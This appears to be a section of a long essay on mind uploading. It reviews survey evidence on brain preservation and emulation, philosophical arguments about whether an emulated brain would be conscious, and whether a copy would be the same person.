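| What might be possible | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| Building an emulation with the animal's long-term memories, using activity recordings from other members of its species | 40% |
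| The same, using recordings from that animal's own brain | 62% |

The first two figures are almost equal, which is odd because creating an emulation would require far more information than decoding a few memories. Respondents probably based both answers on the same judgement about whether structure is enough, without thinking much about the information each task requires.

The median of 41 percent falls between two clusters of answers, one around 10 percent and the other around 75 percent, so a small change in their relative sizes could move it a lot. People who gave high estimates tended to expect their colleagues to do the same, and many may not realise how divided their field is.

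Andrew McKenzie, one of the survey's designers, argues in *How likely is brain preservation to work* (2024) that the sceptics are probably wrong. He reasons that memories that survive cardiac arrest and last for years must have a stable physical form. Researchers could learn how structure determines activity from experiments on other brains, he adds, then apply what they learn to the preserved one. McKenzie concedes that preservation might destroy important molecular details, but thinks the brain stores information with enough redundancy to make catastrophic loss very unlikely.

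The surgical evidence strongly supports the first part of this argument but supports the rest less well. This is because a patient who wakes from deep cooling still has all the molecules that turn structure into activity, while someone reading a fixed brain has to infer what those molecules did. Recordings from the individual would help check those inferences, which may be why the median rises to 62 percent when they are available. A blind test on trained animals, like the one outlined for flies, would give much better evidence than either camp has now.

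Neither group of neuroscientists was clearly more optimistic. The engram experts' median estimate for decoding memories was 30 percent and the COSYNE group's was 50 percent, but with so few experts the gap could easily be due to chance. Respondents who rated themselves more expert on memory storage gave slightly lower chances of building an emulation without recordings from the same animal.

### Dates for a worm, a mouse and a person

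Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation strictly, as a digital brain that works like the original internally and behaves indistinguishably from it. Emulating one person would satisfy the weakest reading of the forecast about copied minds.

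| Median answer | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are approximate because respondents had to choose the nearest year from a short list. The options on either side of 2125 were 2095 and 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. The last year on the list was 2200, followed by "Never", so someone whose estimate was 2250 had no accurate option.

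The dates respondents gave for a human emulation also fit poorly with their probabilities. At least half were 90 percent confident of a human emulation by 2200. Yet the median respondent gave only a 62 percent chance that an emulation would be possible in theory, given a complete structural map and recordings from the same brain. Some may have been thinking of other methods. A simpler explanation is that people who are asked for a year tend to give one. AI researchers similarly gave earlier dates when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. The answers about feasibility make it hard to justify putting the chance of a human emulation by 2226 much above 60 percent.

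Still, only 10.3 percent of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 percent chance of ever existing. The median date of 2125 is later than any date in Schons's range, which is unsurprising, since Schons, unlike most of these neuroscientists, works on emulation.

### A global survey of views on mind and brain

Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, surveyed a much larger group in April and May 2025. They emailed about 280,000 people who had published in neuroscience journals and analysed answers from 2,657. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements, including these:

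| Statement | Agreed partly or totally |
|---|---|
| All human mental activity is "reducible to the functioning of the brain" | 63.62% |
| Future advances "will allow us to read human minds by recording their brain activity" | 38.34% |
| People are "a set of functions that could be implemented in different physical substrates" | 34.69% |
| Neuroscience will achieve "mental uploading", defined as when "a human's mental activity can be transferred to a synthetic device" | 21.85% |

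Navarro-Peña and colleagues did not ask about AI, so their results are not direct evidence about human-level machines. Their statements about uploading and mind reading also had no time limit, so someone who expects uploading in the year 3000 should agree with the uploading statement, even though uploading that late would make the two-century forecast false.

Navarro-Peña and colleagues call their respondents more conservative than those in the earlier survey, because 22 percent agreed about uploading, compared with the earlier figure of 62 percent. But the earlier figure is a median probability under favourable assumptions, not a share of people. If every neuroscientist thought uploading had a 40 percent chance of happening, none might agree that it *will* happen. The two groups could therefore hold much the same opinions.

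Navarro-Peña and colleagues also looked for groups of answers that tended to go together. People who agreed that neuroscience will achieve uploading also tended to think that mental activity reduces to brain function, and that neuroscience will read minds and explain subjective experience. The statement that people are a set of functions, which expresses functionalism, fell into a different group, alongside the denial of free will. This is surprising because functionalism is the usual philosophical reason for thinking that a mind could run on a computer. The percentages imply that more than a third of the functionalists did not agree that neuroscience will achieve uploading, so people can evidently believe that a mind could run in another material without expecting anyone to manage the transfer.

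Researchers in molecular and cellular neuroscience scored higher on the set of optimistic views that included uploading, while clinical neuroscientists and people trained in the social sciences or humanities scored lower. But many respondents had no single settled position. Navarro-Peña and colleagues offered five rival accounts of mind and brain, including dualism, and the shares agreeing with each add up to 219 percent, so the average person agreed with about two.

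### What doctors think of preservation

Doctors know less than neuroscientists about how memory works, but dying patients who wanted good preservation would need their cooperation. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 US doctors in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for health professionals. The survey described an elderly patient whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest and whose brain was intact down to the synapses. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality remained for revival to be possible one day. When asked more generally about revival after preservation, 27.9 percent found it plausible and 47 percent found it implausible.

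Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that 25.5 percent is similar to some success rates in emergency medicine. For example, 22 percent of people who receive resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital survive long enough to be admitted. The comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because that rate comes from counting actual survivors, and nobody has ever revived a preserved patient. Gizmodo's headline, *Neurosurgeons are weirdly optimistic about cryonics for life extension, survey finds*, singles out one specialty. But the median for every specialty was between about 20 and 30 percent, and each had too few doctors for a reliable comparison.

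About 71 percent of the doctors would allow a dying patient to receive a blood thinner solely to improve preservation. If a patient had chosen assisted dying and was already unconscious, 44.3 percent thought it should be legal to start preservation before the heart stopped, and 28.8 percent thought it should not. Starting before the heart stops would remove the delay that has so far damaged preserved human brains.

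### Who answered and who asked

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues told neuroscientists only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, which made it less likely to attract mainly enthusiasts for preservation. The doctors saw a survey title that mentioned "preservation procedures", and those who already knew about preservation gave higher estimates. Learning about preservation may have raised their estimates, or enthusiasts may have read more about it. Navarro-Peña and colleagues got responses from only 1.39 percent of the people they reached, far below the 15 percent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so their percentages may not represent neuroscientists in general.

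All three designers of the memory survey and the doctors' survey work in brain preservation, Gizmodo reports. McKenzie works for an Oregon nonprofit that offers it, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that people should abolish death. They have published their questions, and an advocate would be unlikely to invent a median as low as 25.5 percent. Their interests matter more for the choice of questions. Assuming perfect preservation is a reasonable way to isolate the issue of memory, but people who repeat the result can easily forget the assumption. A post titled *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* calls the survey an extremely important reason for people to reconsider preservation.

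The median shows that many neuroscientists take the idea seriously, but it isn't a reliable estimate, because nobody has a track record of predicting whether preserved brains hold readable memories, and some respondents described their own answers as "wild speculation". It also covers only the first of six conditions that McKenzie lists for a preserved person to return. The others are that the actual procedure comes close enough to the ideal, that the brain stays preserved, that civilisation survives, that someone develops the technology for revival, and that someone uses it on that person. McKenzie thinks the biggest practical problem is the quality of the actual procedure, since people often die alone or far from anyone who could preserve them in time.

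## Whether a copied brain would be conscious

An emulation could match the original brain's workings and behaviour and still have no experiences. No instrument can detect consciousness, so the arguments on both sides rest mostly on thought experiments and on theories developed by studying human brains.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that a copy would be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers defends a principle of organisational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs, regardless of what the components are made of. A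 description of this organisation must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

The argument starts by supposing that the principle is false, so that a silicon duplicate of Chalmers's brain has no experiences. Surgeons could in principle turn his brain into the duplicate one neuron at a time. They replace the first neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, using tiny converters to translate between chemical and digital signals. They then replace a neighbouring neuron, link the two chips directly, and carry on until no neurons remain. Every part of the brain keeps receiving the signals it would have received anyway, so he behaves normally throughout. But if the duplicate has no experiences, his consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade during the process.

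If consciousness vanished suddenly as neurons were replaced one by one, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience, and surgeons could turn that experience on and off by swapping the neuron and its replacement. Chalmers rejects this because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

If consciousness faded during the process, Chalmers argues, it would produce someone like Joe, who is halfway through and watching a basketball game. Joe raves about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a distant rumble. He is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this very implausible. People with some kinds of brain damage insist they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

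The fading argument leaves open whether a silicon brain might have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original brain saw red. To rule that out, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing the brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Red and blue are so different that, if the experience did change from one to the other, at least one step would have to change it noticeably. The surgeons build a silicon version of the tenth replaced in that step, install it beside the living tissue and add a switch between the two. Each time they flip the switch, the apple on the patient's desk looks a different colour to him. But his brain's organisation stays the same, so he shows no surprise and reports nothing odd while the colours "dance" in front of him. Chalmers finds it even less believable that an attentive, rational person could miss this.

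He keeps the switched part small because replacing half a brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. He also concedes that the argument can't exclude very slight differences, such as between shades too similar to tell apart.

### Which premise an opponent should deny

John Searle suggested that the patient's consciousness could fade without the patient being mistaken about it. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies convincingly that, unless the mind is independent of the brain, a new belief must show up in the brain's activity, and none of that activity has changed.

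Another option is to accept a sudden loss of consciousness. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, warn against assuming that only abrupt causes have abrupt effects. A ruler under slowly increasing pressure, for example, stays straight and then buckles. But the chips prevent any such change in how the brain works, so the sudden change would have to be in a physical property that has no influence on behaviour. Chalmers also argues that even where a small change has a large effect, the dependence is continuous, so there are still intermediate cases in which consciousness would have partly faded.

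A stronger objection is that rational people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a real change. Ned Block objects that Chalmers's argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the brain's material, replacing that material would change the patient's experience. According to an argument reproduced on downes.ca, the people Chalmers needs to persuade already distrust the all-silicon duplicate when it reports vivid colours, so they need a reason to trust the half-silicon patient, whose reports come about in the same way. Chalmers can reply that the patient, unlike the duplicate, is conscious and so has experiences to get right. That makes massive error surprising but not impossible, and Chalmers himself presents his argument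 as a case for plausibility, not a proof.

Another objection is that the chips could not exist. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement neuron would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Peter Godfrey-Smith adds that metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine differences in timing all affect what neurons do. Chalmers replies that if silicon can't duplicate a brain's organisation, his principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only systems made of neurons and similar cells to be conscious.

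This defence protects the principle but makes it less useful to anyone planning a copy. Software does have an advantage over a chip in the skull, because programmers can simulate the nitric oxide as well as the neuron. That would take more computing power, as do the more detailed levels of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. But if the programmers left out something that affects behaviour, the replacement argument would no longer show that the copy was conscious.

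### The Chinese room

Searle's main argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is that no program could be enough for a mind. He imagines sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he matches the symbols by shape, follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still does not understand Chinese.

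The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle gives a similar answer to people who propose simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, which is the case closest to an emulation. He imagines a man following rules to open and close valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation reproduces the pattern of firing without the brain's power to cause a mind. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) compares this to a perfect simulation of a stomach, which still can't digest a pizza. He allows that silicon might have the necessary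 causal powers, but argues that it wouldn't have them just by running a program.

Chalmers has a strong reply to the Chinese room argument. Suppose that tiny people replace a brain's neurons one at a time, each passing on the same signals as the neuron did. The people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one person does everything. The result is essentially the Chinese room, reached from a conscious brain by steps that preserved its organisation. The last worker's failure to understand Chinese matters no more than a single neuron's failure to understand it. Memorising the rules changes nothing, because the dispute is about whether a process a person carries out could understand something that the person does not.

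The room also seems simple only because Searle leaves out how much work the man inside would have to do. Schons estimates that a human emulation needs 10^19 operations per second. At one operation per second, a man with a rule book would need about 300 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe, to produce one second of the emulation's mental life, and nobody has reliable intuitions about such a system.

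Unlike a simulation of digestion, some simulations actually do what they simulate. Chalmers gives the example of a simulated computer, and a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives that of a simulated calculator, which still does sums. Searle would answer that the calculator only shuffles symbols that people read as numbers, but he would still have to show that consciousness is more like digestion than like doing sums.

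### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT) by starting from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified, and working out what a physical system would need to have them. The main requirement is that the system's parts affect one another so thoroughly that dividing it in any way would lose something, and a quantity called Φ measures this loss.

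A simplified version shows the idea. Two switches, A and B, each start on or off at random. In one device, each switch copies the other's state at every step. In a second device, each switch keeps its own state. The simplified measure is the information that the whole device's state gives about its next state, minus what each switch's state gives about its own:

φ = I(whole) − [I(A) + I(B)]

In both devices, the current state of the pair determines the next one, so I(whole) is 2 bits. In the first, A's next state depends on B, so A's current state gives no information about it, and φ = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2. In the second, each switch's current state determines its own next state, so φ = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. The full measure also accounts for causes and compares many ways of dividing the system.

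Φ, the measure of consciousness in integrated information theory (IIT), depends on a machine's physical parts and not on its software. In an ordinary computer, the emulated neurons are numbers in memory, which have no direct effect on one another. The processor fetches a few, calculates and writes the results back. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), such a computer would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever program it ran. *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) concludes that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would "experience next to nothing". But under IIT, a silicon brain whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do would be as conscious as a person.

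The most damaging objection to IIT is the unfolding argument, published in 2019 and cited in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026). Engineers can "unfold" a network with loops into one without loops by giving each moment its own set of units. Both networks respond identically to any input of limited length. IIT implies that the looped network has some consciousness and the unfolded one has none, but no experiment on the networks' behavior could confirm this. Supporters can test the theory on people, whose reports everyone trusts, and then apply it to machines, but those tests wouldn't show that physical structure matters when function stays the same. IIT also implies something like dancing qualia, because switching between the two networks would turn experience on and off without any outward sign.

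### The case for living processes

The neuroscientist Anil Seth agrees that ordinary computers are unlikely to be conscious, but for biological reasons. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he builds his case on a theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives and corrects its mistakes. In this theory, a person's experience is the brain's best guess about what is causing those signals. Some guesses concern the inside of the body, and the brain uses them to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad.

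Every cell constantly rebuilds its own material to stay alive. One study suggests that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, there is no neat separation between a neuron's signalling and its upkeep, whereas computer engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware. Timing also matters a great deal in a brain, but a standard computation is defined by the order of its steps and not by their timing. Seth concludes that a conscious machine would probably have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds. He says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

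Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Engineers could build machines that use continuous signals or have to maintain themselves. We also can't infer that consciousness requires life from the fact that every known conscious being is alive. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) points out that every known conscious being also lives on Earth, yet nobody concludes that consciousness is impossible elsewhere.

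The replacement argument creates another problem for Seth. If a metabolic process changes what neurons do, programmers can add it to the emulation. If it does not, changing it could alter a person's experience without the person noticing. Chalmers adds that molecules in the brain change all the time, so everyone's experiences might already be changing unnoticed. Seth can reply that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, just as a simulated storm gets nothing wet. This is consistent, but he has not shown that consciousness needs the real process. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that a copy on ordinary chips would be conscious, but a weaker reason to think that it would not be.

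### The Copernican argument

In June 2026 UC Riverside (2026) publicised an argument that consciousness is probably not confined to biology like that on Earth. The primary paper is by Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*. They argue that:

1. The observable universe has produced, or will produce, at least a thousand species capable of complex cooperation, communication and pursuit of goals.
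2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.

The first premise requires only one such species for every billion galaxies. In one survey of scientists, the median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. Pober and Schwitzgebel support the second premise by citing research on alternative chemistries, such as life that uses silicon alongside carbon in sulphuric acid. The third relies on the Copernican principle that people should not assume they occupy a special position. If only 2 percent of these species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them.

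The third premise is the weakest. Anyone who wonders about being conscious is already conscious, so even if consciousness is rare, our having it may not be luck that needs explaining. Pober and Schwitzgebel could reply that some feature of humans would still have to explain why they were conscious and equally capable aliens were not. If the first two premises are right, this reply makes it reasonable to expect conscious aliens.

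The argument gives little support to the idea that a copied person would be conscious, though. Under the second premise, different organic molecules count as different materials, so all thousand species could be alive and carbon-based. Seth could therefore accept the conclusion without changing his mind about computers. Pober and Schwitzgebel also reject the replacement argument, because they doubt that silicon parts could match neurons closely enough. They allow that *humanlike* consciousness, which an uploaded person would want, may require something very like human neurons. Pober assumes that current computer chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel thinks it is arbitrary to rule them out.

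### Why an emulation is a better candidate than a chatbot

A chatbot trained on human writing will talk about pain and joy because people write about them, whether or not it feels anything. In a companion paper, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) use this kind of reasoning to argue against attributing consciousness to robots designed to imitate its outward signs. The same doubt applies to a machine that imitates a particular person's behaviour.

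An emulation would talk about pain because its makers had copied the structure of a brain, including the pattern of internal events that produces such talk in people. Nobody would have trained it to sound conscious. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) recommends judging a system's *potential* for consciousness by how close it is to known cases such as the human brain. An emulation would share the brain's feedback loops, learning and dynamics, at least in simulated form, while a chatbot shares far fewer of these features. Theories that explain consciousness by such features therefore imply that an emulation is more likely to be conscious than a chatbot, although both would score very low under IIT if they ran on the same ordinary computer.

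Even so, an emulation's testimony could not settle the matter. Let C mean that the copy is conscious and R that it reports being conscious. Evidence changes the odds as follows:

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

An accurate emulation of someone who says "I'm conscious" will say it too, because its makers have reproduced whatever causes those words. Both probabilities in the first bracket on the right are then close to 1, so the report barely changes the odds. Chalmers likewise expects that in his switch experiment he would report a constant red and become even more convinced that he was right. A copy's complaint that it had gone blind would be more informative, but mainly because it would show that the copy was inaccurate.

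Better evidence would have to come from people. Experiments on anaesthesia, sleep and brain injury can show which features of brain activity accompany consciousness, and so rule out some theories. They can't easily separate the effects of a brain's organisation from those of its living material, because in people the two always occur together.

### What each theory implies for three cases

Hardware built like neurons has a physical part for each neuron and connections that carry signals between these parts, as axons and synapses do. The last column is for the case where surgeons have replaced some of a living patient's neurons and the patient's behaviour has not changed.

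| Theory | Emulation on ordinary chips | Emulation on hardware built like neurons | Partly replaced living brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism (Chalmers) | Conscious, if it preserves the brain's organisation in enough detail | Conscious, on the same condition | Conscious, with unchanged experiences |
| Searle | Not conscious just by running the program | Conscious only if the hardware has the brain's causal powers, which is an open question | Possibly shrinking consciousness behind normal behaviour |
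| IIT | Almost no consciousness | Conscious, if its physical causal structure closely matches the brain's | Depends on how the new parts are physically connected |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Very unlikely to be conscious | More plausible, but probably has to be alive in some sense | The living part may remain conscious, but experience could change unnoticed |

Under IIT, the outcome in the last case depends on the implant's design. An implant made of thousands of small parts that affect their neighbours as neurons do could preserve the patient's consciousness. If one conventional processor replaced the whole visual cortex, the theory implies that the patient could lose visual experience while still describing everything in view.

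The choice of hardware therefore matters more for consciousness than for capability. The running costs calculated earlier assume ordinary chips, and only functionalists would confidently expect a copy running on those to be conscious. On hardware built like neurons, a copy would also be conscious according to IIT if the hardware matched the brain's causal structure closely enough, and it would be more likely to be conscious on Seth's view. A person who doubted that ordinary chips would be enough could ask for their scan to be stored until such hardware existed, since the data would not depend on the machine that ran it.

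## Whether the copy would be the same person

Even if a copy is conscious and remembers someone's whole life, it could still be a different person, just as Chalmers and his imagined molecule-for-molecule twin are two people. Philosophers distinguish this exact likeness from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. The morning star and the evening star, for example, are numerically identical because both are Venus. Someone who hopes to wake up as a copy needs numerical identity with it, or some other relation that is just as good.

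### One person, four procedures

Ruth is 70 and wants to have her mind copied. In each version of her story the technology works perfectly.

- **Destructive scan.** The scan destroys Ruth's brain. A computer runs the result, and someone wakes up who remembers walking into the clinic.
- **Harmless scan.** The scanner leaves the brain intact. Ruth gets up and goes home, and the copy wakes up as before.
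- **Two copies.** The scan destroys the brain, and technicians use it to start two copies at the same moment, one in Leeds and one in Lisbon.
- **Slow replacement.** Over ten years, surgeons replace Ruth's neurons with artificial ones that do the same job, a few at a time, while she carries on with her life.

Whether Ruth survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological view, a person continues as long as their memories, intentions and character carry forward, with each state causing later ones. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that an uploaded copy's mental states would resemble the original's and come from them, much as a person's mental states today come from yesterday's. The connection can also be indirect. An old general who has forgotten his boyhood still counts as the same person as the boy if he remembers being a young officer who remembered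 it.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of cause is good enough. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber distinguishes two versions of the psychological view. The wide version accepts any cause, including a scanner, while the narrow version requires the same brain to keep supporting the person's mental life. The narrow version therefore gives much the same answers as theories based on the body or brain, which say that Ruth continues as long as her living organism does, or as long as her brain does.

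Supporters of branching identity think one person can continue as two. They point to people who have survived the removal of half the brain, and to patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the halves to treat epilepsy. Some tests suggest that each half then has its own stream of consciousness, though researchers dispute this. Supporters argue that if a person could survive as either half alone, that person should survive as both when both continue.

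Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological connection and continuity, which he called Relation R, matter in survival, and identity does not. One person can have Relation R to several later people. Parfit thought that once someone knows all the physical and psychological facts, asking whether the copy is really the original person may be an empty question.

| Theory | Destructive scan | Harmless scan | Two copies | Slow replacement |
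|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity (wide version) | Ruth survives as the copy | Original and copy both qualify | Both copies qualify | Ruth survives |
| Continuity of body or brain | Ruth dies | Ruth goes home and the copy is someone new | Ruth dies | Ruth survives if her organism lives on, or if the part-artificial brain is still her brain |
| Branching identity | Ruth survives as the copy | Ruth survives as both | Ruth survives as both | Ruth survives |
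| Parfit | What matters continues in the copy | What matters continues in both | What matters continues in both | What matters continues |

### The duplication argument

The psychological view has a problem when two people qualify as the original person, for example if Ruth is scanned and there is one copy of her in Leeds and another in Lisbon.

1. If psychological continuity is enough for identity, then a = r and b = r.
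2. Identity is symmetric and transitive, so if a = r and b = r, then a = b.
3. But a ≠ b, because one copy can be asleep while the other is awake, and technicians could delete one and leave the other running.
4. Therefore psychological continuity is not enough for identity.

The copies have the same relation to Ruth, so nothing could make one of them Ruth and not the other. It seems to follow that neither is. Extending this to a single copy requires the further premise that what exists in Lisbon cannot affect whether the Leeds copy is Ruth. If that is right, the Leeds copy would not be Ruth even if nobody had made the Lisbon copy.

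Many psychological theorists reject the extra premise. Some add a rule that a person continues only if there is no rival. Others hold the closest-continuer theory, which says that Ruth continues as whoever is most closely related to her. After a harmless scan, that would probably be the woman who goes home. These rules avoid the contradiction, but they have the strange consequence that a technician in Lisbon could prevent Ruth from surviving in Leeds by starting a second copy, without touching the Leeds computer. The Leeds copy could not tell from its own experience whether it was Ruth.

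David Lewis suggested instead that two people had shared Ruth's life all along and that the scan merely separated them. This also avoids the contradiction, but it makes the number of people in Ruth's body at age 20 depend on what technicians do fifty years later. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects Lewis's account and relies on the distinction between a type and its tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token. If a person is like a novel, the copies in Leeds and Lisbon can be two tokens of Ruth without being identical to each other.

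In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract type, as a novel is, and that the leading theories of identity assume it is a concrete, individual thing. It is also unclear whether the type's survival is worth wanting. A novel survives when someone burns one paperback, but a conscious instance of a mind would have good reason to object to being destroyed, even if the type survived.

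Branching identity faces a similar difficulty. The copies are not identical to each other, so Ruth cannot be numerically identical to both, and "survives as both" must mean some other relation. That makes the view very close to Parfit's. The main difference is the claim that Ruth's stream of consciousness flows into both branches. It is hard to think of an observation that would confirm this claim, since each copy would remember being Ruth whether or not it were true.

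Parfit's view handles all four cases most easily, because Relation R does not have to be one-to-one. Accepting it means giving up the ordinary idea that there is always a deep fact about whether someone will still be there tomorrow. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who hope to upload need that idea, because their reason for wanting to survive makes sense only if identity is something beyond physical and psychological facts. It also argues that their reason for thinking they can survive assumes that identity is not. Parfit would reply that they could still care about Relation R for its own sake. But they cannot simply carry over the ordinary fear of death and hope of escaping it.

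### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers gives one argument against surviving a destructive scan and one in favour. The pessimistic argument starts from a harmless scan of Dave, which leaves BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer:

1. In the harmless scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in the harmless scan, he is not Dave in the destructive one either.
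3. Therefore, in the destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.

It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave. Closest-continuer theorists can reject the argument's second premise, but then Dave's survival depends on whether someone else exists. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to treat the scan as a split, in which Dave is identical to neither BioDave nor DigiDave but survives as both in Parfit's sense. This raises the awkward question of whether DigiDave has an equal claim to Dave's house.

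The optimistic argument for uploading uses the transitivity of identity. In it, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Dave₀ is the original, and Daveₙ is the person after n months.

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ = Daveₙ.
2. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ = Dave₀.

An opponent who rejects the first premise has to identify a month in which replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain ends his life. The surgeons could also replace one neuron at a time, and if losing a single neuron can be fatal, the ordinary death of brain cells may be killing people without anyone noticing. An opponent could instead say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave gradually fades away. But the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so the opponent would have to explain why that doesn't make everyone fade away too.

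Chalmers then considers faster replacements. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, and it is hard to see why that should kill him if every slower replacement was safe. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages carry identity from the old brain to the new one. Most people would say that a ship whose crew replaces its planks over many years is still the same ship, but that an exact replica built from scratch is a different one.

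The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about destructive scanning, so at least one has a false premise. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before having such a scan. He is "reasonably confident" that a person would survive gradual uploading, and calls it the safest method. His main reason is that the stream of consciousness is unbroken, which he considers extremely strong grounds for saying that the person continues, especially when memory and character continue too.

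The table above modestly supports his preference. Under every theory listed, slow replacement preserves identity at least as well as a destructive scan, so someone unsure which theory is true would be no worse off, as far as identity is concerned, choosing the slow method. But Sandberg and Bostrom's reasons for expecting destructive scanning to come first suggest that people may have to decide whether to use the riskier method long before the safer one exists.

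### The objections of Corabi and Schneider

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both methods. One of their objections is that ordinary objects move from place to place along a continuous path, but no part of Ruth travels from the clinic to the computer, only information about her. If she woke up in the computer, she would have jumped from one place to the other, which no ordinary object can do.

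One reply is that information always needs a physical carrier, such as an electrical signal, and the carrier follows a continuous path. This shows that nothing magical happens between the clinic and the computer, but not that Ruth is the sort of thing that can travel as information, which Corabi and Schneider doubt.

*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) gives a better reply. Distance is a matter of degree, and even an artificial neuron inside the skull sits slightly to one side of the cell it replaces. If any displacement is fatal, slow replacement must be fatal too. A critic who accepts that a tiny displacement is harmless has to say how far is too far, and any exact limit looks arbitrary.

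Corabi and Schneider can accept that slow replacement is fatal, because they think gradual uploading raises the same problems as instant uploading. Their case is strongest against a version Chalmers describes, in which tiny machines take over the neurons and send their work by radio to a computer elsewhere. Ruth's mind would end up running in a building she had never entered. Their case is weaker when the artificial neurons stay in her head, because her brain never has to jump to another place. They would need to explain why Ruth survives the constant replacement of her molecules but not of her cells. They could reply that a living body replaces its own molecules, whereas surgeons install the artificial neurons from outside. This is a real difference, but nobody thinks an artificial heart valve or a cochlear implant turns its owner into someone else.

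### Whether slow replacement only feels safer

Wiley and Koene argue that nobody can consistently expect to survive the slow replacement of their neurons but die in a destructive scan. They assume that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. They then link the two through an imaginary third procedure, instant replacement. An artificial neuron is placed beside each real one and learns its behaviour, then a master switch makes all the artificial neurons take over at once.

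A destructive scan differs from instant replacement mainly in where the new brain is, and instant replacement differs from slow replacement only in speed. At 1,000 neurons a second, slow replacement takes about 1,000 days, and the surgeons could shorten it one second at a time until it was instant. If no single second can make the difference between life and death, all three procedures must have the same result. This doesn't establish whether the person survives, and a pessimist could accept every step and conclude that slow replacement kills.

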